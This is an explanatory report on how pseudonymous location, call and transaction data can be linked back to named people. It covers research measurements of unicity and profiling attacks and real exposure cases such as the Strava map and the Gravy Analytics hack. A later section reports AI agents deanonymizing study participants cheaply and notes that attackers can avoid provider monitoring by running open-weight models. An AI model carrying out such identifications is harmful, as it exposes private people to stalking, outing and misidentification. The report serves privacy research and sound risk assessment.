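Suppose two of Ana's weeks are 0.5 apart and the first is 0.6 from one of Ben's. The loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.15, so training adjusts the network to bring Ana's weeks closer together or push Ben's away. If Ana's weeks stay 0.5 apart, the loss is zero once Ben's week is at least 0.75 away, and this triplet no longer changes the network. Over many triplets, the network learns to rely on features that stay constant for one person and differ between people.

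The last step is a nearest-neighbour search. The attacker computes the vector for the target's known week, measures its distance to everyone's vector in the anonymous dataset, and picks the closest.

To train the network, the attacker needs several weeks of data in which some people keep the same code, but the target need not be one of them. In a separate, smaller test at two steps, Creţu and colleagues identified about 61% of people whether or not the training data included those people or those weeks.

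### How many phone customers the attack identified

The phone data covered 35 weeks. The first 15 were the anonymous dataset, and the attacker drew on the other 20 for information about the target. The table shows how often the right person was the closest match, or among the closest ten or hundred, when the attacker had the target's data from the week right after the dataset ended. The last column gives the best result when the attacker had several weeks of the target's data and chose the candidate who was most often the closest match.

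| Reach of the graph | Closest match | Top 10 | Top 100 | Closest match, several known weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 14.7% | 34.7% | 61.9% | 19.4% (20 weeks) |
| Two steps | 52.4% | 77.2% | 92.4% | 66.0% (16 weeks) |
| Three steps | 56.7% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 69.3% (13 weeks) |

A random guess would be right 0.002% of the time. Most of the gain comes from the second step, which adds the behaviour of the target's contacts. The third step adds little, perhaps because it brings in so many people (about 120 on average, compared with 17) that the neural network loses the differences between them. Creţu and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on the accuracy a better neural network could reach.

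Waiting helped, but slowly. At two steps, accuracy fell by about 1.7 percentage points a week and was still 24.3% after 20 weeks, compared with 5.8% at one step. The experiment ended at that point, so it is unknown whether accuracy would have kept falling or levelled off. Accuracy also dipped in four weeks, each of which contained a national holiday. This fits the idea that the network relies on people's weekly routines, which holidays disrupt.

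The risk was uneven. Over the 20 weeks, the attack at two steps identified 87% of people at least once, but it identified 38% of them more often than chance would explain if everyone were equally exposed. People with more interactions were easier to recognise.

The 43,606 customers were not typical, however. Creţu and colleagues included only people who had been in contact with at least five other subscribers in each of the 35 weeks, which excludes light users and anyone who left the company or stopped using the phone for a week. Active people are easier to identify, so the average accuracy for all customers would probably be lower. A real file could also contain millions of candidates. Accuracy fell more and more slowly as the group grew, which suggests that the attack would still work on a larger file, but the researchers did not test one.

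The attack was also tested on Bluetooth data, which shows whose phones were near each other. Contact-tracing apps collected such data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among 587 university students followed for four weeks, the one-step version picked the right person 26.4% of the time and had them in its top ten 60.1% of the time. The 26.4% is higher than the 14.7% for phone calls, but the phone data had 74 times as many people to choose from, so the difference does not show that meetings are more revealing than calls.

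### How realistic the attacker is

The attacker needs a complete record of the target's interactions for at least a week. For the one-step graph, a jealous partner or a thief might get this from the target's phone. The two-step graph is much harder to obtain because it also includes all the interactions of the target's contacts. The phone company has this information, and a government may too. Creţu and colleagues note that American intelligence agencies could collect three-step graphs around suspects under the Patriot Act, until a 2015 law limited them to two steps. The 52% figure therefore applies to powerful attackers and to companies that keep their own old records under new codes. For most other attackers, the figure is 15%.

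The attacker must also know which node is at the centre of each graph. This is a mild assumption, because they know whose phone their own record came from, and if the dataset is one large graph, they can treat each customer in turn as the centre. But each person's pseudonym must stay the same throughout the week, because the attacker needs to link that week's interactions to build a profile.

The third assumption is that the target is in the dataset, which is reasonable for a phone company's archive of its own customers. But an outsider may not know which company the target used, and a nearest-neighbour search always returns someone, even if the target is absent. The success rates for phone calls do not account for these false matches.

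In *Expanding the attack surface*, Tournier and de Montjoye (2022) tested a profiling attack on the locations of half a million phone users, both when the target was certain to be in the dataset and when the target might be absent. When the target was certain to be present, the attack identified 79% of people from five later weeks of their movements, and this rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each further week of delay. They then added targets who were not in the dataset and estimated how likely each match was to be right from how far the best candidate stood out from the second best. Even at the highest proportion of absent targets they tried, only 3.3% of the matches rated more than 95% certain were wrong. An attacker who knows roughly what share of the population a file covers can therefore avoid most false matches, though some people will remain unidentified. The same attack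 identified 65% of 85,000 customers of an online grocery service from what they bought, so profiling is not limited to calls and movements.

### Recognising people by timing alone

Contact times alone can link a person's accounts, even if a company removes all information about who contacted whom. Somin, Erhardt and colleagues (2025) show this in *Temporal fingerprints for identity matching across fully encrypted domains*. They present it as a way to expose coordinated fake accounts, but it would also work on an honest user's accounts.

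The method relies on people acting in bursts, with many actions close together and then a long pause. For each account, Somin and colleagues list the gaps between consecutive actions and calculate the share of gaps shorter than each length of time, such as a minute or an hour. They then compare two accounts by the largest difference between these shares. If 70% of the gaps in one account are under ten minutes and only 40% in the other, the difference is at least 30 percentage points, and the accounts probably belong to different people. The comparison works even if the two accounts are active at different times.

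Somin and colleagues tested this on Ethereum, a public blockchain where one account can trade thousands of digital tokens. They treated the trade in each token as a separate marketplace, hid the account numbers, and tried to match the same trader across marketplaces. They then used the hidden numbers to check their matches.

They report most results as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true pair (two profiles of one trader) gets a better score than a randomly chosen false pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Their method reached an AUC of 0.78 across 500 marketplaces with more than 250,000 traders a day. After 52 weeks, it still correctly identified 35% of profiles.

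At an AUC of 0.78, most of the pairs an attacker accepts can still be false, because false pairs vastly outnumber true ones. About three in 1,000 of the possible pairs in this test were true. A cut-off that accepts 60% of true pairs might also accept 20% of false ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, the attacker would then accept about two true pairs and 199 false ones. The best matches were much more reliable, with around 96 of the top 100 correct, so the method can link a few traders with confidence but is poor at linking everyone.

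The phone study shows that an attack needs a very high AUC to pick one person out of many candidates. When Creţu and colleagues used only a person's own call volumes, timing and durations, the attack had an AUC of 0.916 but identified just 2.7% of people. The one-step attack had an AUC of 0.990 and identified 14.7%, and the two-step attack had an AUC of 0.998 and identified 52.4%. Each target had 43,605 wrong candidates. If each of them had only a 1% chance of matching the target more closely than the target's own data from the other week, about 436 would still rank ahead of the right person on average.

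The 35% that Somin and colleagues identified after a year is not directly comparable with the 24% that Creţu and colleagues identified after 20 weeks, because the first comes from Ethereum trading and the second from phone records. Somin and colleagues' method requires less information, since it doesn't need contacts, call types or durations. It can also link a person's accounts on different services, even if the person deals with entirely different people on each. But they tested it only on financial trading, and mainly on accounts with at least 20 transactions a day. Some of those accounts are probably run by software, which may trade at more regular times than a person does. It is not yet known whether someone's trades could be matched to their phone calls.

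Linking two pseudonymous accounts does not by itself reveal who owns them, but an attacker who can identify the owner of one can then identify the owner of the other. *Pseudonymity at Risk* (Smirnov, Schmid and Victor, 2026) shows that social media posts and leaked data can connect Ethereum activity to its owner.

How often a company changes its codes matters more than whether it changes them at all. Monthly codes give an attacker several complete weeks of data to profile. Britain's contact-tracing app reportedly planned to use daily codes. These would leave too little data for the weekly profiles that Creţu and colleagues used, unless someone, such as the server's operator, could link a user's codes from one day to the next. Even within a single day, the timing of a very active account's interactions might still identify it. Neither study tested how well daily codes would protect someone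 who makes only a few calls.

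## How few places and times single out one person?

Four places and times are usually enough to single out one trace among a million or more, even if an attacker knows each time only to the hour and each place only to the nearest phone antenna. The census blocks where they live and work are enough to single out most American workers. People are slightly harder to single out in larger datasets, but the effect is much smaller than one prominent critic calculated. An attacker must still link a unique trace to a person, and attempts to match two real sources of location data have succeeded far less often than one would expect from these figures.

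### How researchers measure unicity

A point in a mobility trace is a place combined with a time, such as tower 40 at 9:00. Unicity is the share of people whose trace is the only one in the dataset that fits a given number of known points. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, define it as a probability. Pick a person at random, draw p points at random from that person's trace, and call this set of points P. Let M(P) be the number of traces in the dataset that contain every point in P. Then

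unicity with p points = probability that M(P) = 1

M(P) is never less than 1, because the person's own trace always fits.

Say that a phone company has recorded five people three times each on one day.

| Trace | 8:00 | 9:00 | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tower 12 | Tower 40 | Tower 7 |
| B | Tower 12 | Tower 40 | Tower 31 |
| C | Tower 12 | Tower 23 | Tower 7 |
| D | Tower 5 | Tower 40 | Tower 7 |
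| E | Tower 5 | Tower 23 | Tower 31 |

One known point singles out nobody, since every point in the table occurs in at least two traces. Two points can be enough. Only B was at tower 12 at 8:00 and at tower 31 at 18:00, but both A and B were at tower 12 at 8:00 and at tower 40 at 9:00. Each trace contains three pairs of points, and nine of the 15 pairs fit only one trace, so unicity is 60% with two points. With three points it is 100%. The share of pairs that single out a person varies widely, from all three of E's pairs to none of A's.

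Real traces contain too many combinations to try every one, so researchers draw some at random. With one random pair per person, the estimate for the table above could range from 20% to 80%, but such errors average out over thousands of people. Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018), in *There goes Wally*, had the traces of more than 30 million phone users. Comparing all of them would have taken over a million billion comparisons, so they drew points from 30,000 people and searched for those points in everyone's traces.

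### Four points among 1.5 million people

In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone data from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location by the hour and to the nearest antenna. Four random points singled out 95% of people. Two were enough for about half, according to a survey of the field by Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues (2019), *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing*.

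Most of the random points that singled people out probably came from their routines rather than from rare trips. In the phone data that Farzanehfar and colleagues used, ten places accounted for 85% of an average person's records. They also shuffled each person's places and times, so that someone recorded at the office at 10:00 might appear there at midnight, and unicity hardly changed. Traces are unique mainly because so many combinations of places and times are possible that few people share even a handful of them.

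Other datasets give similar results. In *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), by de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million credit-card users. Pyrgelis and colleagues found that in a single day of phone data, with times to five minutes and places to 200 metres, two points singled out 35% of people, three 80% and four 95%. Mishra and colleagues singled out 97% of 100,000 people in a Japanese GPS dataset with just two points. The share was lower in phone records from Shenzhen, where, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, four points singled out nearly 75% of people and further points raised this only to about 80%. Many of the city's subscribers rarely made calls, which may explain the limit, since a trace with few records gives an attacker little to match.

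The risk is greatest for people who move around a lot and visit places that few others do. Pyrgelis and colleagues compared people whom three points always singled out with people whom three points almost never did. The first group had visited an average of 17 places that day, and the second between five and six.

De Montjoye and colleagues also made their data less precise, and found that unicity decays approximately as the 1/10 power of the resolution. The tenth root of a number grows very slowly, so precision has to fall a long way before unicity falls much. Read as a simple proportion, the rule would be

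unicity after coarsening ≈ original unicity × k^(−1/10)

where k is how many times coarser the data has become. For data ten times coarser, the factor is 0.79, which would lower unicity from 95% to 75%. Halving it would take data 1,024 times coarser.

Such a simple proportion is a poor guide to other datasets. When Pyrgelis and colleagues made times 12 times coarser, from five minutes to an hour, the proportion would have predicted a fall from 95% to 74%. They measured 35%. When they widened the grid squares from 200 metres to one kilometre, it would have predicted 81%, and they measured 92%. The loss of precision in time did protect people against an attacker with four points, but ten points still singled out 81% of them at hourly precision. (Whether blurring is a workable defence is a separate question, which depends on what the data is for.)

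### Home and work

Many attackers know where a person lives and works, which is more useful to them than random points, which are a convenient test. A trace usually reveals both places, as it did in Ana's week.

Golle and Partridge (2009), in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, calculated how many American workers share the same combination of home and work locations. They used a Census Bureau dataset with the home and workplace of 103 million workers in 42 states. Census blocks, the smallest areas in the dataset, often coincide with city blocks, and census tracts are about as populous as ZIP codes. The table shows the size of the group in which a worker is hidden, including the worker.

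| Precision of home and work | Median worker | Most exposed 10% | Most exposed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Census tract | 21 | 3 or fewer | 1 |
| County | 34,980 | 446 or fewer | 92 or fewer |

A worker's home tract or work tract alone reveals much less than the two together. The median tract was home to about 1,500 workers, but the median worker shared a combination of home and work tracts with only 20 others. About a quarter of workers were in a group of five or fewer with the same combination. People who work in their home tract are harder to single out because many of their neighbours do the same, but 94% of workers work in a different tract.

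The Census Bureau does not publish the real records, so Golle and Partridge used synthetic data, in which the bureau had generated workers' homes statistically to preserve the overall pattern of commuting. They got nearly identical results from three independently generated versions, which rules out a fluke of one version but cannot show how closely any of them matches the real number of people who share a rare commute.

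Phone records support the general finding that a few places can single out a person. Zang and Bolot (2011) studied about 20 million customers of an American phone company over one month. They ranked the places where each customer's phone appeared most often, assuming the top two would usually be home and work. As Fiore and colleagues report, the top place alone singled out nobody. The top two singled out 5% of customers at the level of ZIP codes. The top three singled out about half at the level of network cells, and 85% at the level of sectors, which are parts of a cell. When the attacker was also assumed to know one fact about the target's social ties, whether they called more than 20 different people a month, unicity rose by around 50% on average.

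In the Japanese data, Mishra and colleagues found that 68% of people had a unique combination of home and work areas. Adding their next most visited place raised the share to 91%. These figures are much higher than the 5% for American tracts, but the dataset covers only 100,000 people, and many of the people who were unique in it probably share their home and work areas with people outside it.

### Does a larger dataset hide people?

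The same doubt applies to the study of credit cards. El Emam (2015), writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that the study's 1.1 million people were probably a 5% sample of some 22 million adults who could have had cards. A person who is unique in a sample may match other people in the rest of the population, so risk should be measured on the population.

An extreme case shows that the logic is sound. Suppose each of the 22 million adults has one double, so nobody is unique. In a random 5% sample, 95% of the people sampled would still appear unique because their doubles would be missing. El Emam estimated that the true unicity in the population was about 1%.

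Farzanehfar and colleagues tested how quickly unicity falls as the population grows. They took random samples of different sizes from three months of phone data on one million people, with times recorded to the hour and places to about a square kilometre. Three known points singled out 98% of people in a population of 100,000 and 93% in a population of one million. Four points still singled out 98% of the one million.

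For larger populations, Farzanehfar and colleagues built a statistical model that generates artificial traces from the hours at which people use their phones, how often they visit their main places, how many records they leave and where the antennas are. Their estimate that four points single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million comes from this model. It calls for some caution, because the model gives about 99% for 20 million people, higher than the 98% measured among one million, although unicity should fall as a dataset grows. The results also depend on the model's inputs. When the researchers varied these to represent other kinds of dataset, four-point unicity among 20 million people averaged 88% but fell as low as 43%.

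They also proved a lower bound that does not depend on the model. Suppose that a random stranger's trace has probability q of fitting the attacker's points. In a dataset of n people, the probability that no stranger's trace fits is

(1 − q)^(n − 1)

If q is one in a million, this is 37% for one million people, 14% for two million and 5% for three million. The first million strangers lower it by 63 percentage points, the second by 23 and the third by 9. Unicity is an average of many such curves, one for each possible set of points, so it is also convex, meaning that it falls more and more slowly as the population grows.

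A convex curve never drops below a straight line that touches it. Farzanehfar and colleagues therefore measured how fast unicity fell between 900,000 and one million people and assumed the worst case, that it would keep falling at that rate. With four points, unicity fell by about 1.3 percentage points per million people. At that rate, it would fall from 98% to 22% over another 59 million people. With five points, unicity fell much more slowly, so the lower bound for 60 million people is 87%.

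The proof assumes that people's traces are independent of one another, apart from large-scale patterns such as commuting. This is untrue of couples and colleagues who travel together. The error matters little if the smaller dataset is a random sample of the larger one, because the chance that someone's partner is also in the data then grows in proportion to its size, and a linear decline does not violate the bound. It could matter if a company added people in groups, for example by introducing family contracts.

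El Emam's method assumes that everyone in the full population is either unique or matches exactly one other person. Under this assumption, unicity falls in a straight line from 100% as the population grows. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the method on their own data. With two known points, unicity among 200,000 people was 86%, a loss of 14 percentage points. A straight line implies five times that loss among one million people, which would leave 30%, but they measured about 70%. They also proved that the method always gives the lowest estimate compatible with the sample, rather than a likely one.

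Pyrgelis and colleagues did not need to extrapolate, because their dataset already covered more than 30 million people. Four points singled out 95% of people at the finest precision and 35% when times were given to the hour. The lower figure comes from a single day, and they expect that a longer period would make people easier to single out. The estimate of 1% was for card purchases and this dataset records phone locations, so these results do not directly refute it. Still, they show that people can be singled out even in a very large dataset, and that the precision and length of the traces can matter more than the number of people.

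### Why a unique trace is not an identified person

Unicity tests give the attacker an advantage that real attackers lack. They take the attacker's known points from the dataset itself, so the points are always correct and the target is always in the dataset.

Suppose an attacker saw the person behind trace C at tower 23 at 9:00 and at tower 7 at 18:00, but misremembers the first tower as tower 40. The points now fit traces A and D but not C. An attacker can allow for such errors by accepting nearby places and times, but strangers' traces then fit more easily too.

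The target may also be missing from the data. If a customer of another phone company was near tower 12 at 8:00 and near tower 31 at 18:00, trace B is the only one that fits, but it belongs to someone else. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017) calls this a fundamental difference from a unicity test, since most records in one dataset probably have no match from the same person in another. The study compared the records of 2.8 million phone users and 3.3 million transport card users in Singapore. According to Fiore and colleagues, it estimated that about 8% of users could be matched with a week of data and about 33% with a month. These are estimates because nobody knew which phone belonged to which card.

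Wang and colleagues (2018) knew which records belonged to the same person. They had the phone records of more than two million people in China, along with locations that some of the same people had shared through a social network and a review app. Fiore and colleagues report that existing matching methods were right well under 20% of the time, even with tens of known points. A new method by Wang and colleagues, which allowed for errors in place and time and filled in missing points, was right at most 40% of the time. This is a serious risk, but it is far below the 95% of people whom four error-free points single out.

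Finally, a unique trace has no name on it. To identify its owner, the attacker needs another source that connects the places with a person, such as an employment directory. Golle and Partridge assumed that if such a link exists, someone will find it. Because a company deciding whether to publish data cannot know what other sources an attacker has, this assumption is prudent, but it does not measure how often attackers succeed.

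People can be harmed without being singled out, as with the callers of the debt-advice line. Fiore and colleagues describe a study of Wi-Fi records from 150,000 users at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Three random points from a trace were not enough to single it out in 35% of cases. In 40% of those cases, though, all the traces that matched the points had the same two most visited places, so an attacker would still have learned those places.

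### How accuracy changes with the size of the population

Many identification methods have been tested on only a few hundred or a few thousand people. Rocher and colleagues developed a formula to predict the average chance that such a method would pick the right person in a larger population. They call this chance correctness and write it as κ.

Suppose that the attacker knows one fixed fingerprint for each person, such as a combination of home and work. People with the same fingerprint form a group, and guessing at random within a group is right for one member on average, however large the group is. Correctness is therefore the number of different fingerprints in the population divided by the number of people. If a random person has probability πᵢ of having fingerprint i, the chance that at least one of n people has it is 1 − (1 − πᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all fingerprints gives

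κ(n) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − πᵢ)ⁿ]

Nobody knows all of these probabilities. Rocher and colleagues assume that they follow a Pitman–Yor process, a flexible statistical model with two parameters, d and α. The expected correctness is then

κ(n) = (1/(nd)) × [Γ(1 + α) × Γ(n + d + α) / (Γ(d + α) × Γ(n + α)) − α]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. A larger α means more variety, and a larger d means that more people have rare fingerprints. A researcher measures correctness on at least two small groups, finds the parameters that fit best, and then inserts the size of the larger population.

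In an example from Rocher and colleagues, a method is right for 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, and the formula predicts 21% for a group of 10,000. Accuracy can fall this way if, for example, there are about 2,150 equally common fingerprints. The method would then be right for 98% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. In a group of 10,000, nearly all the fingerprints are in use, so accuracy is roughly 2,150 divided by 10,000, or about 21%.

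A large population protects people better against some identification methods than others. Accuracy falls much more slowly as the population grows when many people have rare fingerprints. Rocher and colleagues predict that one face-recognition system would pick the right person from a single photograph 62% of the time among 7.5 billion people. By contrast, the attack by Creţu and colleagues that uses only a person's own calls loses accuracy quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates.

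Rocher and colleagues checked the formula against 476 measured curves. When they predicted the result for a full dataset from a tenth of it, the typical error was 5 percentage points for fixed fingerprints, 4 for random sets of points like those in unicity tests, and 10 for methods that learn to recognise people from approximate information, as the attack on calls does. With only a hundredth of the data, the errors grew to 12, 10 and 18 points. The prediction for faces extrapolates much further, from one million people to the whole world, and nobody has tested the formula over that range. The theory behind the formula covers only fixed fingerprints, so its success with random points and learned profiles is an empirical finding. Like a unicity test, the formula also assumes that the target is in the data.

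## How does a pseudonymous trace become a named person in practice?

An attacker usually links a pseudonymous trace to a name by finding the person's home. A phone's location at night suggests a home address, its location during working days suggests an employer, and public records often connect the two to one person. In a 2007 experiment, an automated attack that used only drivers' homes named about 5% of the drivers. In June 2026, AI agents that also used workplaces correctly named 42% of a small group of Swiss volunteers, for about $5 per correct name. Location data that companies sold or lost has also exposed people outside experiments, though nobody knows how often this happens.

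### From a trace to an address

The tower records of Ana's week would not be enough for this, because thousands of people live near tower 12. The GPS positions that apps collect can point to a single building. Suppose that Ana's phone spends most nights at a house where a public directory lists three adults, and most weekdays at an architect's office that names its staff on its website. Only Ana appears in both lists. Combining home and work narrows the candidates sharply because few people share both, as Golle and Partridge found in their commuting data.

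The inference fails for many people. Someone who works nights or often sleeps at a partner's flat will seem to live somewhere else. In a large apartment block, the same position fits dozens of households, and many people aren't listed in any public directory. The attacker may then end up with no name or the wrong one.

An attacker who is interested in one particular person can start from that person rather than from a trace. They already know where the target lives and works, so they look for a phone that regularly appears at both places. This requires no directory, and it can work even if it would fail for most other people. The two experiments below measured how often an attacker can get from an unknown trace to a name, but some of the best-known real cases began with a known person.

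### An experiment with 172 drivers

Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tested the attack on 172 drivers who had disclosed their names and home addresses. The drivers were Microsoft employees and adult members of their families, and they kept a GPS receiver in the car for at least two weeks. Krumm then treated the traces as pseudonymous, estimated where each driver lived, and looked up that location in a free online directory.

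Finding the driver's home was the easier part. The best of Krumm's four methods used the car's last stop of the day, and half of its estimates were within 61 metres of the driver's address. Assuming that people spend more time at home than anywhere else worked almost as well, with a median error of 67 metres.

Getting from a position to a name was much harder. An error of 60 metres can point to a house several doors away, and the reverse geocoding service, which converted positions into street addresses, was also inaccurate. Even the best method found the right home address for only 22 of the 172 drivers. The most successful methods named nine drivers, or about 5% of the total.

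The directory was also very incomplete. When Krumm looked up the addresses that the drivers themselves had given, it returned the right name for only 33%. It had no entry for 43% and listed somebody else at 11%. The remaining 13% were in buildings with several homes. Even a perfect method of finding homes would therefore have named only about 57 drivers.

Krumm added that an attacker might be unable to tell which names were right. But Krumm also expected geocoding and directories to improve, because they had many harmless uses.

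### The same task given to AI agents

Nineteen years later, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave the task to AI agents, which are language models that can search the web, read what they find and choose their next step without human direction. The 43 participants, all recruited in Switzerland, agreed to let the researchers use their home and work addresses but were not tracked. The researchers generated three weeks of artificial location points around each person's addresses, with gaps and errors like those in the data that brokers sell, and added invented leisure stops. The agents could consult only public sources and could not contact anyone or use fake profiles.

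The researchers also searched the web themselves and concluded that 25 participants were identifiable, two could be traced only to a household, and 16 could not be traced at all. The table compares these judgements with the agents' results.

| Researchers' own judgement | Agents named a person | Agents found only a household | Agents gave no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
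| Traceable to a household | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Not traceable | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

The agents returned 19 names, of which 18 were right. Those 18 people were 42% of all participants and 72% of the 25 whom the researchers judged identifiable. For two of the seven they missed, the agents found the right household, which reveals at least the person's surname. For two others, they found the right name but rejected it because they considered the evidence too weak.

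Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. All 43 attempts cost about $96, or $5.35 per correct name, not counting the work of building the system. The agents worked on four cases at a time and finished them all within a day.

Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but the two percentages have different denominators. Krumm's denominator includes the many drivers not listed in the directory, so the corresponding figure from the Swiss study is 42%. Alternatively, one can compare the 72% with Krumm's success rate among listed drivers, which was 16% (nine of about 57). Either way, the improvement is large, but not all of it comes from AI. The Swiss agents also had workplace locations and a web with far more personal information than in 2007, while Krumm had to work with real journeys and cars parked some distance from their owners' homes.

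The 42% is not a reliable estimate for the general population. The participants were a convenience sample, and 33 of the 43 were named on a company website, probably a larger share than among all adults. Nineteen were in a public residential register, and the agents identified such people more readily. The agents also relied on other Swiss public registers that some countries lack. Even if the 43 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 57%.

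The artificial traces could have made the task easier or harder. They always centred on the right addresses, so the agents never had to deal with someone who splits the week between two homes. But the invented leisure stops contained no clues, whereas a real trace might lead to a sports club that publishes its members' names.

Another weakness of the 72% figure is that its denominator depends on how well the researchers searched. Anyone they overlooked counts as unidentifiable, even if a better investigator could have found that person. They also did not time their own searches or test a human investigator under the same conditions, so the study does not show how much faster or cheaper the agents were than a person.

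The high accuracy of the names might not carry over to a broker's file either. Suppose public sources could identify only 100 of the 1,000 people in a file. At the rates in the Swiss study, the agents would correctly name 72 of them and give wrong names to 50 of the other 900 (one in 18), so about 40% of the names would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because it extrapolates from the agents' single wrong name, but it shows why an attacker who tries to name everyone in a large file could misidentify many people.

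### When investigators' time is no longer scarce

People who write under pseudonyms have long had some protection because identifying them would take hours of work. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that AI agents greatly weaken this protection. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, summarised what each had written, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agents correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and about 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

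Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous writers because they had not tried to hide. A smaller test used real anonymised interviews with scientists about their work. Among 33 who had discussed their past research, the agents appeared to name nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge this by hand because nobody had published the right answers. The researchers argue that the agents use the same clues a skilled investigator would, and that the main change is the cost.

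Later studies support this. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, re-examined the film ratings that Netflix once released without names. They found that agents could identify 79.2% of people from very few ratings, compared with 56.0% for a conventional matching method. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested models on 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people. The five best set-ups each identified 47% to 48%. For the six strongest set-ups with web access, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were right. This partly solves the problem Krumm described of not knowing which names to believe. But the interviews were based on people who had publicised themselves on Reddit, so these rates too are probably higher than for the average person.

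Companies that provide AI models can train them to refuse such requests, and the Swiss results depend on how the chosen model's safeguards worked at the time. An attacker can avoid a provider's monitoring by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Two of the five best set-ups that Wen and Li tested used such models. Instructions to protect privacy lowered average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6% on a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify. However, in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already come across it while searching.

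All three studies used text or film ratings, not locations. They are relevant to mobility traces because the last stage of identifying someone is similar. Once an attacker has an approximate address and a likely employer, they still have to search public sources and weigh the evidence.

### People exposed by real location data

Real cases can show that location data identifies and harms people outside experiments, but not how often. A case becomes known only if a journalist, a hacker or a victim makes it public, and nobody counts failed attempts or successes that the attacker keeps quiet.

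The most detailed investigation is Thompson and Warzel's *Twelve Million Phones, One Dataset, Zero Privacy* (2019). Anonymous sources gave the two New York Times journalists a location-data company's file of more than 50 billion positions from over 12 million American phones, covering several months of 2016 and 2017. The file contained no names, but the journalists report that in most cases a home and an office were enough to identify someone. They easily identified scores of prominent people, including military officials with security clearances. They followed a senior Defense Department official from the 2017 Women's March to his home and discovered that his wife had also been at the march. According to the Benton Institute's *How to Track President Trump*, which summarises a companion article, they needed only minutes to track President Trump's movements through the phone of someone in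 his entourage.

The journalists named people only with their permission. One was a Microsoft engineer whose phone was at Amazon's headquarters on a Tuesday afternoon, a month before he started a job there. He and a singer traced from a cathedral service both discussed the findings with the journalists, which is good evidence that these two identifications were right. The article gives no success rate, and the journalists concentrated on people in positions of power, whose addresses are often easy to find. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because the file is not public.

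In January 2018, a public world map of exercise routes recorded by users of the fitness company Strava drew attention. *U.S. Soldiers are Revealing Sensitive and Dangerous Information* (Sly, 2018) reports that the map covered two years, and that Strava said it had 27 million users. The map combined 13 trillion GPS points and gave no names. Nathan Ruser pointed out on Twitter that American bases were clearly recognisable, and journalists then used the map to examine known sites in countries such as Iraq and Somalia and to find others that were not widely known, according to Fortune (2018).

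A map that combines everyone's movements can still expose one person's route if nobody else records activity there. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) contrasts the millions of runs in New York's Central Park, which hide one another, with the patrol route of a single soldier on a base. Satellite images already showed most of the military sites, but the map added where people moved within and around them. Fortune warned that this could help someone plan an attack. The map alone did not identify any soldier by name.

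In the third case, a priest who was the top administrative official of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops resigned in July 2021, shortly before The Pillar, a Catholic news outlet, published a report about his private life. Religion News Service reported that The Pillar had obtained "commercially available" location data from a vendor it did not name. Based on this data, The Pillar alleged that he had visited gay bars and used the dating app Grindr.

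The data contained no names. According to Motherboard, The Pillar and its partner identified a phone that had appeared at the bishops' staff residence and headquarters, at meetings the priest attended, and at his family's lake house. They already knew whom they were looking for, so they only needed to find a phone that matched his known movements. The resignation is public knowledge, but the match rests on The Pillar's own account. *Top U.S. Catholic Church official resigns* reports that The Pillar hired an independent firm to authenticate the data. Outsiders could not check the match without the data, and an accusation like this can end a career even if the match is wrong. Carlisle (2021), in *A Catholic Priest's Alleged Grindr Outing and Data Privacy*, notes that the priest had made no public statement and that Catholic and LGBTQ advocates condemned the report as homophobic.

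In January 2025, the location-data broker Gravy Analytics was hacked. According to The Record's *Major location data broker reports hack to Norwegian authorities*, Gravy's parent company, Unacast, told Norway's data protection authority that someone had used a stolen access key to reach the company's cloud storage and had obtained some files. Unacast was still investigating whether the files contained personal data. The hackers claimed to have much more, and Sherman (2025), in *These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker*, reports that they threatened to publish all of the company's location data unless it paid a ransom.

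The samples the hackers posted contained millions of positions in the United States, Russia and Europe, and more than 146,000 devices in Norway were affected, according to TechRadar's *Privacy of millions worldwide compromised as huge data location broker got hacked*. The samples confirm the breach but not its full extent. Gravy and its subsidiary Venntel advertised that they collected over 17 billion signals a day from about a billion phones, according to the FTC, as cited by The Record. Once such a file is public, anyone who knows where a person lives and works can search it for that person's phone, and the company cannot recall the copies.

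### How companies collect and use the data now

The Gravy files also included a list of thousands of apps, among them Tinder, Candy Crush, and apps for prayer and for tracking pregnancies. Even the fact that a phone uses a pregnancy app is sensitive. 404 Media's *Candy Crush, Tinder, MyFitnessPal* concluded that much of the data probably came from advertising auctions, not from code the apps' developers had written, so many developers may not have known that their apps were a source.

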